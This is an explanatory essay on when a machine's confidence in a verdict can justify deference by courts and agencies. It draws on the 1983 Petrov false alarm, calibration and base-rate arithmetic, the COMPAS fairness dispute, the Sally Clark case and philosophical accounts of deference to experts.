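# When an AI system's confidence in a verdict can justify deference by courts and officials

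## What a machine's confidence is, and what deferring to it means

Courts, benefit agencies and police forces increasingly receive conclusions calculated by machines, for example that a face on a video belongs to a certain man, that a claimant has committed fraud or that a defendant is liable. Here, a verdict is a machine's conclusion about a particular case that an institution may act on. It often comes with a score, a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely" to signal how likely it is to be right, and this signal is the machine's confidence. An institution defers when it lets the verdict settle or strongly shape its own conclusion. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when confidence gives an institution good reason to defer, partly because "confident" and "defer" each have several meanings.

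### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow from which the Soviet Union watched for American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer. The alarm came from Oko, a satellite system that the Soviet Union had brought into its command structure only that year. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that ground radar gave Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack and that the satellites were meant to stretch this to 30. The screen showed one launch and then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", as Petrov recalled thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, and he was right. (Forden and colleagues have him taking no action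 at all, but Petrov described the call himself, and Pavel Podvig, one of the three, has since written on his research site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that he reported the alarm as false.)

The BBC interview is the best source for Petrov's reasons, because it gives them largely in his own words. He was suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system announced a launch, and he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances. Radar operators also told him that they had registered no missiles. Forden and colleagues add the reason that most retellings favour, which is that Petrov understood that the United States would open a war with a massive strike and decided that nobody starts one with five missiles. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) traces this to his training, which had taught him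 to expect hundreds.

The small number of missiles was better evidence of a false alarm than the empty radar screens. A real first strike would very probably have involved more missiles, but radar picks up missiles only well after launch, so the screens would have been empty in the first minutes either way. Petrov stayed unsure. "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was," he told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), and he put the odds at even. One correct guess at even odds is weak evidence that officers who overrule such a system would do better than the system over many alarms.

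The probable cause was sunlight. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the satellite, the American missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors with a brightness like that of a rocket's exhaust. They call this a guess, but Petrov gave the same explanation in TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), attributing it to a six-month investigation. If it is correct, the signal resembled a launch, and the "highest" rating was based on that resemblance. More checks of the same sort would not have helped against a reflection that the designers had not foreseen.

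### Four kinds of confidence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories according to a numerical score. In *Problems with Probability*, an article on how judges might use AI predictions, Casey and Niblett imagine a cyclist, Pattie, who is hurt swerving to avoid a speeding car. A camera has caught a blurred licence plate, and recognition software gives an 80 per cent probability that the car was Xavier's and a 20 per cent probability that it was Yvette's. Programs of this type commonly compute a raw number *z* for each candidate, take *e* to the power *z*, and divide the result by the sum of these terms over all candidates, so that the percentages add up to 100. Raw numbers of 2.0 and 0.6 give 80 and 20 per cent. If the car belonged to a third person whom the software never considered, the two percentages would still add up to 100. If training had left both raw numbers twice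 as large, the ranking would be the same, but the percentages would be 94 and 6.

Officials often don't see the score, because someone has set a threshold above which the program just reports a match. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021) remind judges in *AI for Judges* that AI "predicts; it does not conclude". Oko's "highest" confidence rating was similar to a reported match, because it was a label based on the tests a signal had passed.

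Forensic software often reports a likelihood ratio instead, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Programs such as STRmix, which laboratories use on DNA samples that mix material from several people, compare the probability of the measured profile if the suspect contributed to it with its probability if an unknown person did. The ratio describes the strength of the evidence, and a court has to combine it with whatever else it knows about the suspect to get a probability that the claim is true. A ratio of 1,000 therefore does not make it 99.9 per cent probable that the suspect contributed. If the sample would certainly look as it does had he contributed, and one person in 1,000 would fit it equally well by chance, then about 500 other people in a city of 500,000 would fit it too.

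A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, allows other kinds of measurement. It writes its answer in small pieces, and at each step it computes a probability for every piece that might come next. If the only permitted answers are "liable" and "not liable", an engineer can read off the probability of each. Researchers also train small separate programs to estimate, from the model's internal activity, whether an answer is correct. Or they ask the model the same question twenty times and count the answers. If seventeen are "liable", agreement is 85 per cent. None of these figures appears in the answer, so someone has to extract them. Agreement measures only how consistently a model gives an answer. A model that has picked up a wrong date from its training text may repeat it all twenty times.

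The model may also write "I am 90 per cent certain" or "almost certainly". It generates these words in the same way as the rest of its answer, so a reader cannot tell from them alone whether they reflect the model's internal probabilities or only the way people write when they are certain. How far they track the truth in present models has to be tested by experiment. But a judge or caseworker using a chat window usually has no other indication of the model's confidence.

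These signals can differ for the same verdict. A model could output "95 per cent" beneath an answer that it gives in only 12 of 20 attempts. A report that "the system was 90 per cent confident" therefore leaves out which number this was and where it came from. A reader could take the figure at face value only if the system were calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

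### Four strengths of deference

If a benefit agency's program marks a claim as fraudulent with 80 per cent confidence, the agency can ignore the verdict or defer to it to some degree. At the weakest, the caseworker gives the verdict weight, considering it alongside the bank records and the claimant's explanation before forming a view of the whole. A stronger form is to presume the verdict right until someone rebuts it. The caseworker then starts from fraud, and the claimant has to show that the program erred, which is hard if she cannot find out how it reached its result. In a still stronger form, the caseworker adopts the verdict and signs a finding of fraud without examining the claim separately, although the rules would let him decide otherwise. In the strongest form, the verdict is binding, so the payment stops and no caseworker has the power to restart it on his own judgment.

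Written rules do not always show which of these is happening. An official may have full authority to depart from the machine's verdicts but, with only a few minutes for each file, adopt every one in practice.

The Soviet warning system combined a strong and a weak form of deference. Petrov's instructions came close to binding him. According to the BBC, protocol required a decision based on the computer readouts, and the operators who saw no missiles were only a support service. Podvig argues that the alarm carried less weight higher up. It travelled automatically to at least three higher levels of command, ending with the General Staff, but on a warning alone the leadership could at most issue a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate. On his account, it would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, also told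 the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited, though for radar confirmation. If they are right, the Soviet state as a whole gave the machine's verdict only some weight. The BBC, by contrast, calls retaliation almost certain. Podvig's version seems better grounded because he sets out the procedure step by step, though he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

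An institution can also vary how strongly it defers according to the machine's confidence. Casey and Niblett consider a court that adopts the machine's prediction when the predicted probability of liability is below 5 per cent or above 95, and leaves the cases in between to judges. This changes the law fairly little, but it also saves less time. If the court narrows the middle range to clear more of its backlog, the machine gradually comes to decide nearly every case.

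### Reliability, sureness and entitlement

People often confuse three questions: how reliable the system is in general, how confident it is in this case, and whether the institution is entitled to act on its answer. Evidence that helps answer one of them may do little to answer the others.

A system's general reliability is how often it has been right over many cases of a certain sort. Baker and colleagues cite an FBI figure for its face-search software, a detection rate of 86 per cent when the search returned at least fifty candidates, with a steep fall for shorter lists. The figure is old and no guide to current software, but the arithmetic still applies. If at most one of fifty faces belongs to the person sought, the average chance for any single face is under 2 per cent. A detective who cites 86 per cent for one photograph from the list is wrongly applying the search's detection rate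 to one man. A reliability figure also applies only to the conditions in which testers measured it. Baker and colleagues expect the same software to do worse on the population of another country, and they doubt that a tool designed to identify offenders who would benefit from alternatives to prison is equally reliable for deciding sentences.

A system's confidence in a single case may not match its track record. Oko had almost no track record, and Petrov said its makers had rushed flawed hardware into service, yet it gave its highest confidence rating five times in one night. Conversely, a system with an excellent record may be only 55 per cent confident in a particular case.

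Entitlement is a question of law and ethics. Baker and colleagues suggest that a court ask whether the body had authority to act as it did, what process it owed the person and whether it provided that process, and whether the use fits constitutional values. A face match at 99 per cent may rest on images that the police had no right to collect. A fraud score of only 30 per cent may still be enough to justify a letter asking for documents, because the letter burdens the claimant so little.

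Petrov's case shows that someone can be entitled to defer to a machine's verdict even when the verdict is wrong. He told the BBC that if he had passed the alarm on, nobody would have said a word against it. He correctly judged the alarm false, but he was officially reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook and received no official recognition. In a 2004 interview cited in *Nuclear Near Miss* (Johnson's Russia List), he explained that honouring him would have meant blaming somebody for the fault, most likely the influential scholars who designed the system.

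### Standards of proof, and what "80 per cent liable" can mean

Standards of proof partly settle when a court is entitled to act on a claim, by fixing how strongly a party must establish it. Most civil disputes, over debts, contracts or injuries, use the standard "more likely than not", also called the balance of probabilities or the preponderance of the evidence. The claimant wins if the probability that her claim is true is above 50 per cent. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that the evidence must leave no doubt about guilt that a sensible person would take seriously. Courts have mostly declined to put a number on this, and scholars who need one for the sake of argument often use 90 or 95 per cent. The usual explanation for the higher criminal standard is that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, whereas in a civil case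 a mistake against either side is about equally bad.

Casey and Niblett defend the civil rule with an urn that holds 80 black balls and 20 white ones. Someone who guesses the colour of each ball unseen and always says "black" is right 80 times in 100. Someone who says "black" 80 times and "white" 20 times can expect to be right 64 times with black and 4 times with white, or 68 in all. (Their article prints 72 by mistake.) A court that wants to make the fewest mistakes about facts should therefore treat a probability of 80 per cent as if it were 100. On this view, the blurred licence plate raises no new problem, and the court should find that the car was Xavier's.

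Now suppose everybody agrees that Xavier was driving. Pattie wants a million dollars from Delivery Inc., for which he drove, and the company is liable only if he was its employee and not an independent contractor. Canadian law has no sharp test for this. Judges look at how much control the company had, whether he drove his own car, his chance of profit and several other things. A program trained on earlier judgments gives 80 per cent for "employee". Unlike the same figure for the licence plate, this is a forecast of a ruling. It means that if a hundred such cases came to court, judges would find an employee in eighty and a contractor in twenty. The plate had a correct reading that the camera failed to show clearly, but Casey and Niblett argue that there is no correct answer behind the forecast, and the division may reflect only differences among judges.

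They conclude that courts should not apply the 50 per cent rule to forecasts. If courts did, a hundred claimants who each had an 80 per cent chance would all win, instead of eighty of them. Most civil cases settle for roughly the expected result, so a claim with an 80 per cent chance of a million dollars is now worth about $800,000. Under the rule it would be worth nearly the full million, and a claim with a 20 per cent chance would be worth nothing. Two claims at 49 and 51 per cent, which now settle for similar sums, would be worth nothing and about a million, and the parties would start to fight over which program the court should use. The alternatives also have problems. A court could award 80 per cent of the damages, but then a defendant with a 2 per cent chance of losing would always pay something. It could also choose eighty defendants in every hundred by lot and hold them liable, but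 few people would consider that just.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held instead that even hard cases have a right answer, which judges can miss. If he is right, the forecast is also evidence about that answer, but it is only as good as the judges whose rulings it extrapolates, and it will repeat their shared mistakes with high confidence. Either way, a bare "liable, 80 per cent" could be about the facts, the ruling or some blend of the two. Pattie has to win on both points. If each stands at 80 per cent and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 64 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 49 per cent, so each finding alone meets the civil standard but the claim as a whole is more likely to fail than to succeed.

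There are four main positions on when an institution should defer to a confident machine. Some hold that it should follow whichever source is more accurate, and should stop correcting a machine that outperforms its own officials. Others think officials should weigh the verdict as one piece of evidence alongside everything else they know about the case. A third group says an institution should never decide against a person on confidence alone, however high. A fourth disregards the machine's own confidence and accepts only the reliability that outsiders have demonstrated by testing the system on cases with known answers, under conditions like those of its real use.

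## When a stated probability can be taken at face value

To take a stated probability at face value is to adopt it. When a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, a listener who takes her at her word becomes 60 per cent confident of rain himself. Philosophers express this as a rule about conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true:

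P(H, given that the source gives H a probability of x) = x

Here H is a claim, such as that it will rain or that a claimant has committed fraud, and P is the listener's own probability. Philosophers disagree about how closely a listener should follow this deference principle when the source is good but imperfect. Officials who use a machine's score are usually in this position.

### Experts in the strict sense

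The principle began as a rule relating a person's present confidence to his future confidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that if someone supposes he will be 25 per cent sure of rain tomorrow, he should, on that supposition, be 25 per cent sure of it today. Spohn (2023) notes that the logician Haim Gaifman interpreted the rule more generally. In Gaifman's terminology, an expert is a source whose probabilities one adopts in this way. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) borrowed the term from Gaifman's 1988 work and asked when anyone should be treated as an expert.

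Elga points out that a listener who adopts a forecaster's number relies on her in two respects. He assumes that she has all the relevant information he has, and that she responds to it properly. A drunk forecaster may have the satellite pictures and still draw the wrong conclusion. For a fraud program, the information is the fields it reads from a claim, and the equivalent of good judgment is training that lets it turn those fields into a sensible number. An official needs grounds for relying on both the fields and the training.

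Elga thinks that we almost never have grounds to trust an adviser completely. Someone who believes a forecaster when she is confident of snow will decide that she has gone mad if she is confident that it will rain eggplants. Similarly, an official who reads that a two-year-old is 99 per cent likely to be hiding wages should suspect a mistyped date of birth, and Petrov suspected a computer error when his system reported an attack that made no military sense. Elga adds that even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because nobody is certain of their own ability to pick good advisers.

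### Trusting a source without copying its numbers

The principle also has a logical problem with sources that doubt themselves. Suppose a forecaster is only 70 per cent sure that her own probabilities are the best available. A listener who supposes that they are the best must, under that supposition, be 100 per cent sure of it. But the principle also requires him to adopt all her probabilities under that supposition, including her 70 per cent for the same claim. He can't do both, so the principle rules out deferring to her, even though it is plainly sensible to listen to competent people who know they may be wrong.

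Several philosophers have proposed that a listener adopt the probabilities the forecaster would have if she learned that she was the expert. Pettigrew and Titelbaum compare principles of this kind in *Deference Done Right*. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show that this proposal is too permissive. Their example is a source that always gives only 20 per cent to whichever of two possibilities is true. If it learned that it was the expert, it could infer the truth from its own probabilities. A listener can therefore satisfy the principle while knowing that every bet he places on the source's actual advice will lose.

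Their own proposal is that "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". Someone defers to a source if he would rather have any decision he might face made with the source's probabilities than with his own, while his aims stay the same. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, under which, if he learns that the source's estimate of some quantity is at least t, his own estimate should be at least t. For example, if he learns that the source is at least 75 per cent confident in a claim, he should be at least 75 per cent confident too, but he does not have to match the exact figure.

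*Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains these results, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is always 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent confident of rain. Her listener starts at 40 per cent. If he learns only that her confidence is 75 or above, he raises his own to 75. But if he learns that it is exactly 75, he raises his only to 70, because he knows that she is slightly overconfident at that level. The post claims that he should still let her bet for him if he has to choose between her judgment and his own before he hears her number.

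A bet that wins $27 if it rains and loses $73 if it does not shows why. It is worth accepting only if rain is more than 73 per cent likely. The listener would refuse it on his own, but Alice would accept it when her probability of rain is 75 or 100 per cent. The post's figures imply that she is at 75 five times as often as at 100. Over five days at 75, the listener can expect to lose $15, and on one day at 100 he wins $27, so letting her decide leaves him $12 better off. If he could hear her probability first, he would accept only at 100 and keep the full $27.

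A benefit agency's fraud program might produce probabilities that lead to better decisions than its officials' guesses. It would still be a mistake to write "75 per cent" into a finding when the agency knows that 70 per cent of the cases given that figure are fraudulent. The agency would do better to correct the figure first, and perhaps to combine it with its own evidence.

### Calibration and resolution

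An official usually cannot tell whether a program deserves trust by examining how it works, but he may have its record. Calibration connects that record with the deference principle. If all he knows about a claim is that the program gave it an 80 per cent probability of fraud, and that 80 per cent of the claims it rates at 80 per cent are fraudulent, then his own probability of fraud should be 80 per cent.

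A calibrated program can still be useless. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a program gives every claim a 20 per cent probability of fraud. The program is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20 per cent of the claims with that figure are fraudulent. But it does not help the agency choose which claims to examine, because it lacks resolution, the ability to separate cases that turn out differently.

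The Brier score, which meteorologists developed to grade forecasts, measures both properties at once. For each case, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Then square the differences and average them. A lower score is better. If the cases are sorted into groups by stated probability, the score splits exactly into three terms:

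Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the squared gap between each stated probability and the share of true cases in its group, averaged over all cases. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, also averaged over all cases. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the cases, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every program here.

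Two more programs illustrate the terms. A "sorter" gives an 80 per cent probability of fraud to 200 claims, of which 160 are fraudulent, and 5 per cent to the other 800, of which 40 are fraudulent. An "overconfident sorter" divides the claims the same way but gives 99 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Program | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
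| Sorter | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Overconfident sorter | 0.0085 | 0.09 | 0.0785 |

The overconfident sorter breaks the deference principle badly, since one in five of the people it rates 99 per cent likely to be guilty is innocent. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is still half that of the perfectly calibrated program that gives everyone the same probability. Anyone with enough cases whose answers are known can easily repair the sorter by replacing 99 with 80 and 1 with 5. Relabelling cannot help the constant program, because it doesn't distinguish between people. Resolution is therefore the scarcer property for an institution choosing between systems, though the calibration error is what matters for a person about whom a court has just read "99 per cent".

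A better Brier score does not by itself justify deferring to a source, because whether a source is good enough depends partly on the decision it is used for. Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust in a source's estimates of a quantity is equivalent to expecting those estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting a better Brier score is a much weaker condition, as a court case adapted from one of their examples shows. A judge thinks that 40 per cent of defendants are guilty. A program gives half of them a 90 per cent probability of guilt, and 80 per cent of these are guilty. It gives the other half 40 per cent, and all of these are innocent. The program's Brier score is 0.165, while the judge's is 0.24 if he stays at 40 per cent for everybody. But if the court convicts only above 85 per cent, the judge convicts nobody using his own estimate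 and half the defendants using the program's. The second result is worse by the court's own standard, since only 80 per cent of those convicted are guilty.

### How the base rate changes what a score means

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent, and runs them through a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. The detector flags 190 of the 200 fraudulent claims and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so 190 of its 680 flags, or 28 per cent, are right. Many people would call this detector 95 per cent accurate and expect 95 per cent of its flags to be right.

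The same calculation is quicker in odds. A flag is 19 times as probable for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one (95 per cent against 5 per cent), a likelihood ratio of 19. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so after a flag the odds of fraud are 19 to 49, which is a probability of about 28 per cent.

If a program is calibrated, 95 per cent of the cases it scores at 95 per cent turn out as predicted. Such a score already takes the base rate into account, but only the base rate among the cases used for calibration. Developers often train and test fraud detectors on files with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, because otherwise the program would see too few examples of fraud. Suppose that on such a file 95 of every 100 claims scored at 95 per cent are fraudulent. Since the file holds equal numbers of both kinds, a fraudulent claim is 19 times as likely as an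 honest one to get this score. If an agency then uses the program where honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, the odds that a claim with this score is fraudulent are 19 to 49. That is a probability of about 28 per cent, even though the program is unchanged and every test result was correct.

The program would have to give a score of almost 99.9 per cent on the developers' file to justify 95 per cent confidence at the agency. Alternatively, the agency could convert the scores by multiplying their odds by its own base-rate odds divided by the developers'. This correction assumes that fraudulent claims look the same in both places, and that honest ones do too. It also requires the agency to know how much fraud there is, and undetected fraud is hard to count. If the true rate is 1 per cent instead of 2, a score of 95 per cent means a 16 per cent chance of fraud. If the rate is 5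 per cent, it means a 50 per cent chance. An official who doesn't know which of these rates is right cannot say whether the person in front of him is probably honest.

How cases reach the program matters for the same reason. If the agency runs the program only on claims that have drawn a credible tip, and 30 per cent of those are fraudulent, the same score means an 89 per cent chance of fraud. The score is then fairly safe to rely on, but it becomes badly misleading if the agency starts to screen everyone.

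### How sure is sure enough to act

Even when a probability deserves full trust, the right decision also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the person is guilty, A the harm of acting against an innocent person and B the harm of failing to act against a guilty one, and assume that correct decisions do no harm. The expected harm is (1 − p) × A if the official acts and p × B if the official holds back, so acting does less expected harm when p is greater than A ÷ (A + B).

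When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 per cent. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent.

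The probability of fraud needed to justify an action depends on the action, so even a weak fraud score can justify a letter asking for documents. If sending one to an honest claimant is a twentieth as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold for the letter is about 5 per cent, and the agency's flag, at 28 per cent, is well above it. If stopping an honest claimant's payments is three times as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold for stopping them is 75 per cent, and the flag is far below it.

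How bad each error is remains in dispute, and the threshold depends heavily on it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to identify someone who will reoffend is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as wrongly marking someone as high risk. Those ratios give thresholds of 28 and 6 per cent respectively. At 6 per cent, a court would treat people as dangerous even when they were overwhelmingly likely not to reoffend. This follows from the estimates, and someone who finds it intolerable probably thinks they undercount the harm the penalty does to people who would not have reoffended.

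With a threshold in place, Total Trust has a simple meaning for an institution that takes only one kind of decision. Of the verdicts to which the program gives a probability of 91 per cent or more, at least 91 per cent must be true. This is less demanding than calibration, and it can hide errors near the threshold. Suppose a program gives 100 defendants a 91 per cent probability of guilt, and 88 of them are guilty. It gives another 100 defendants 99 per cent, and 99 of them are guilty. Across all 200, 93.5 per cent are guilty, so the court does better by its own standard if it convicts them all than if it convicts none. But 12 of the people at 91 per cent are innocent, and the standard would allow only 9. A defendant at or just above the threshold can legitimately complain that the program's accuracy at higher scores has hidden its overconfidence about people with scores like his.

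### When one score serves two groups

If a score is equally trustworthy for two groups of people, it may seem that the system treats both groups alike. Chouldechova showed that such a score nearly always produces different rates of error in the two groups if their base rates differ. She works with programs that sort defendants into high and low risk according to whether they are likely to reoffend, and with three properties of the result. Precision is the share of people marked high risk who do reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program marks low risk. The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom it marks high risk. If p is the base rate, the definitions alone imply that

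false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a program assesses two groups of 1,200 people. In both, 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend (a precision of 0.6), and it misses 35 per cent of those who will reoffend (a miss rate of 0.35). In the first group, half will reoffend, which is 600 people. The program flags 65 per cent of them, or 390. These are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it flags 650 people in total, including 260 of the 600 who will not reoffend, or 43 per cent. In the second group, 40 per cent will reoffend, which is 480 people. The program flags 312 of them and 520 people in total, including 208 of the 720 who will not reoffend, or 29 per cent. A flag is therefore equally likely to be right in either group, but people who will not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

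*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that have no cut-off. If a score is calibrated within a group, the scores in the group add up to the number of people in it who will reoffend. Let p be the share of the group who will reoffend, x the average score of people who will not, and y the average score of people who will. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives (1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which can be rearranged to x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p). If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too, unless the score predicts perfectly, with x at 0 and y at 1. The proof makes no assumption about how the program works, so it applies to any imperfect program, however it is adjusted.

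These results explain one of the best-known disputes about machine predictions in court. COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions, including the sentence Eric Loomis challenged before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. It compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues,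 2016), which describes the method, added that the scores correctly predicted reoffending 61 per cent of the time but violent reoffending only 20 per cent of the time.

The tool's maker, Northpointe (now equivant), rejected the charge. Its *Response to ProPublica* says that ProPublica misdefined terms and misused error rates, and the company's analysis showed that a high-risk mark was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants. Similarly, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reports that each score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, because it thought that counting medium scores as high risk inflated the false positives. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the company tells users in its own guide that supervision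 agencies take an interest in medium scores, and that the disparity grows to three to one if only the top category counts.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had their central numbers right. The scores were approximately calibrated by race, so a 7 meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants, but the error rates were unequal at every cut-off she tried. Of the black defendants, 51 per cent reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white ones. By her equation, that difference alone makes the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants if precision and miss rates are the same for both groups. The rest of the near-doubling comes mainly from the lower miss rate for black defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the disparity while keeping its scores equally trustworthy for both groups.

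The disparity may still be harmful. Chouldechova considers a rule that adds a fixed extra penalty for everyone marked high risk. Suppose the penalty is a year in custody, and the rule wrongly marks as high risk 43 per cent of the people who would not have reoffended in the group with the higher base rate, and 29 per cent in the other group. Such people would then spend, on average, about seven and a half weeks longer in custody if they belong to the first group. A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then it would punish people with the same probability of reoffending differently because of their race. Choosing between these outcomes is a moral decision, and Chouldechova herself insists that fairness is not a statistical concept.

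The data also include only the reoffending that comes to the notice of police and courts. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and scores calibrated to the records would be too high as predictions of what black defendants will do. Comparing the scores with the same records cannot reveal this. The defence of COMPAS is therefore strong against the claim that its scores mean different things for different races in these data, but weaker against doubts about the data themselves.

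### Evidence the source lacks, and the class a person belongs to

Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, which makes rain much more likely. His forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. Even if she is perfectly calibrated, he would be foolish to adopt her figure. He should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru, as opposed to an expert.

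Suppose a program gives 100 benefit claims an 80 per cent probability of fraud because large deposits have appeared in the claimants' accounts, and 80 of the claims are indeed fraudulent. Ten of the 20 honest claimants have a letter from an insurer that explains the money, and two of the 80 fraudsters have forged one. Only two of the 12 claimants with letters, or 17 per cent, are fraudsters. An official who adopts 80 per cent for one of these 12 is therefore wrong, even though the program is perfectly calibrated. The official could defer to the probability the program would have given if it had the letter, but no such probability exists if the program has no field for the letter. A human forecaster could be told about the letter and revise her estimate, whereas with the program the official has to work out the letter's effect himself.

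Calibration is also a fact about a class of cases, and every person belongs to many classes. Suppose that one program, which reads only age and occupation, gives a claimant a 10 per cent probability of fraud, and another, which reads only bank records, gives her 60 per cent. Both can be calibrated on the same population, because 10 per cent of the people who get her score from the first program have committed fraud, as have 60 per cent of those who get her score from the second. An official who knows both figures can't adopt both, and he can't tell from the programs' calibration which figure is closer to the right one, or whether the right one lies between them.

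A British murder case shows how badly a figure for a class can mislead a court. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of killing her two baby sons. A paediatrician had told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was about one in 73 million. He had squared the rate of roughly one in 8,500 for a single death in families of similar age, income and smoking habits. But after the first death the Clarks also belonged to the class of families that had already lost a baby, whose risk of another death may well be higher because any genetic or household cause could still be present. The figure also left out how rarely mothers kill two babies, which the jury needed to know to compare the two explanations. Hilborne (2026) recounts in *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case “could still occur”* that the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in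 2003 because a pathologist had not disclosed test results pointing to a natural death, and that the court said the statistical error would have been enough on its own. In the same article, Charles Feeny, a barrister, and Carolina Stamboulid, who runs a scientific consultancy, argue that a similar failure could still happen where a probability depends on specialist assumptions that lawyers and jurors cannot see.

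## The case for following the more accurate machine

An official who receives a machine's verdict usually has his own view of the case. Preemption is the position that he should set that view aside if he has good reason to believe that the machine is right more often than he is. The machine's verdict then replaces his own reasons rather than being weighed against them.

### Replacing one's own reasons

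The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, one person normally has authority over another if the second person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first than by deciding alone. A climber, for example, has reason to avoid crevasses. If she avoids more of them by following her guide's instructions than by reading the snow herself, the guide has authority over her on the glacier. The guide's instruction already takes the state of the snow into account, so she would count the snow twice if she weighed it against the instruction.

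The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this account from actions to beliefs. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates her thesis that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons on the matter. She thinks people may believe in this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting the authority's belief than by forming their own. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she thinks an authority need not be a person, and that thermometers and GPS systems qualify.

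Her main support is Raz's track-record argument, which Keren sets out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. An investor is deciding whether to sell some shares, and all he knows about his adviser is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. If he gives his own judgment some weight when they disagree, he will sometimes go against her. But she is right in most of their disagreements, and he cannot tell which ones she gets wrong. Going against her therefore lowers his expected accuracy, and he can match her accuracy only by always following her.

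Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption with a different argument, which Hexsel reconstructs in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. Suppose a layperson learns that an expert is 80 per cent confident of something, and then adds a piece of evidence the expert has already considered. However little weight she gives it, her confidence will move away from 80 per cent. She has good reason to think the expert's figure reflects the evidence better than any figure of her own, so she should expect her new figure to be worse.

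Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* compares a layperson's own evidence, once she has an expert's judgment, to the impressions of someone who sees red widgets and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. However vivid the red is, it is no longer evidence of the widgets' colour. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer.

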